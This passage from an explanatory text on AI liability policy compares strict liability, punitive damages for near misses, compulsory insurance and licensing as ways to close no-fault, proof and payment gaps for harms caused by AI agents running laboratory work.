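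Strict liability wouldn't close the other two gaps completely. The patients would still have to show that the bacterium came from the laboratory, and the operator would need enough money or insurance to pay. Unless operators were required to have one or the other, companies could limit what they pay by putting their riskiest work into small subsidiaries with few assets.

Higher damages could make up for cases that victims lose for lack of proof. If victims of a particular kind of accident win only half the time, doubling the award restores the average cost to the company. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a different use for extra damages. He is concerned with disasters so large that no company could pay for them or no court would survive to judge them. He wants courts to award punitive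 damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly.

Suppose one in every 1,000 leaks of a certain kind would cause a $4 billion epidemic. Each smaller leak then represents $4 million of expected harm for which nobody would collect damages. Adding that amount to the damages for each smaller leak would make the company take the risk of an epidemic into account. The one-in-1,000 figure is hard to establish, though, because estimates of pandemic risk from laboratories have differed by factors of many thousands. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for serious misconduct. And a near miss that injures nobody, such as a dangerous request that the software blocks, wouldn't normally give anyone a claim.

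Extra damages do not strengthen a developer's incentive to build safe agents if the developer already cannot pay the full award. A developer with $0.2 million has the same amount to lose whether the court awards $4 million or $8 million.

Licensing can deal with all three gaps before an accident, because the regulator decides who may run an agent and on what conditions. A licence for growing pathogens could require tests of the batch limit, a copy of the logs held by an outside organisation, and proof of insurance. Licensing would not compensate anyone by itself, and the regulator would need to know which precautions work.

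| Remedy | No-fault gap | Proof gap | Payment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the operator | Closes it | Removes the need to prove carelessness, but not causation | No effect |
| Damages above the loss | No effect without strict liability | Makes up for the claims that victims lose | No effect |
| Compulsory insurance | No effect | No effect | Closes it up to the policy limit |
| Licensing | Can demand more than ordinary care | Can require better records and penalise missing safeguards | Can require insurance or minimum assets |

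Shavell warns that requirements for insurance or minimum assets can shut out careful developers with little money, whose agents would do more good than harm, along with the dangerous ones. A university spin-off with a well-tested agent might be unable to afford insurance that a large competitor with a worse agent could easily buy. A regulator could reduce this problem by basing the required amount on what the agent is allowed to handle, with much less required for dye and water than for live bacteria.
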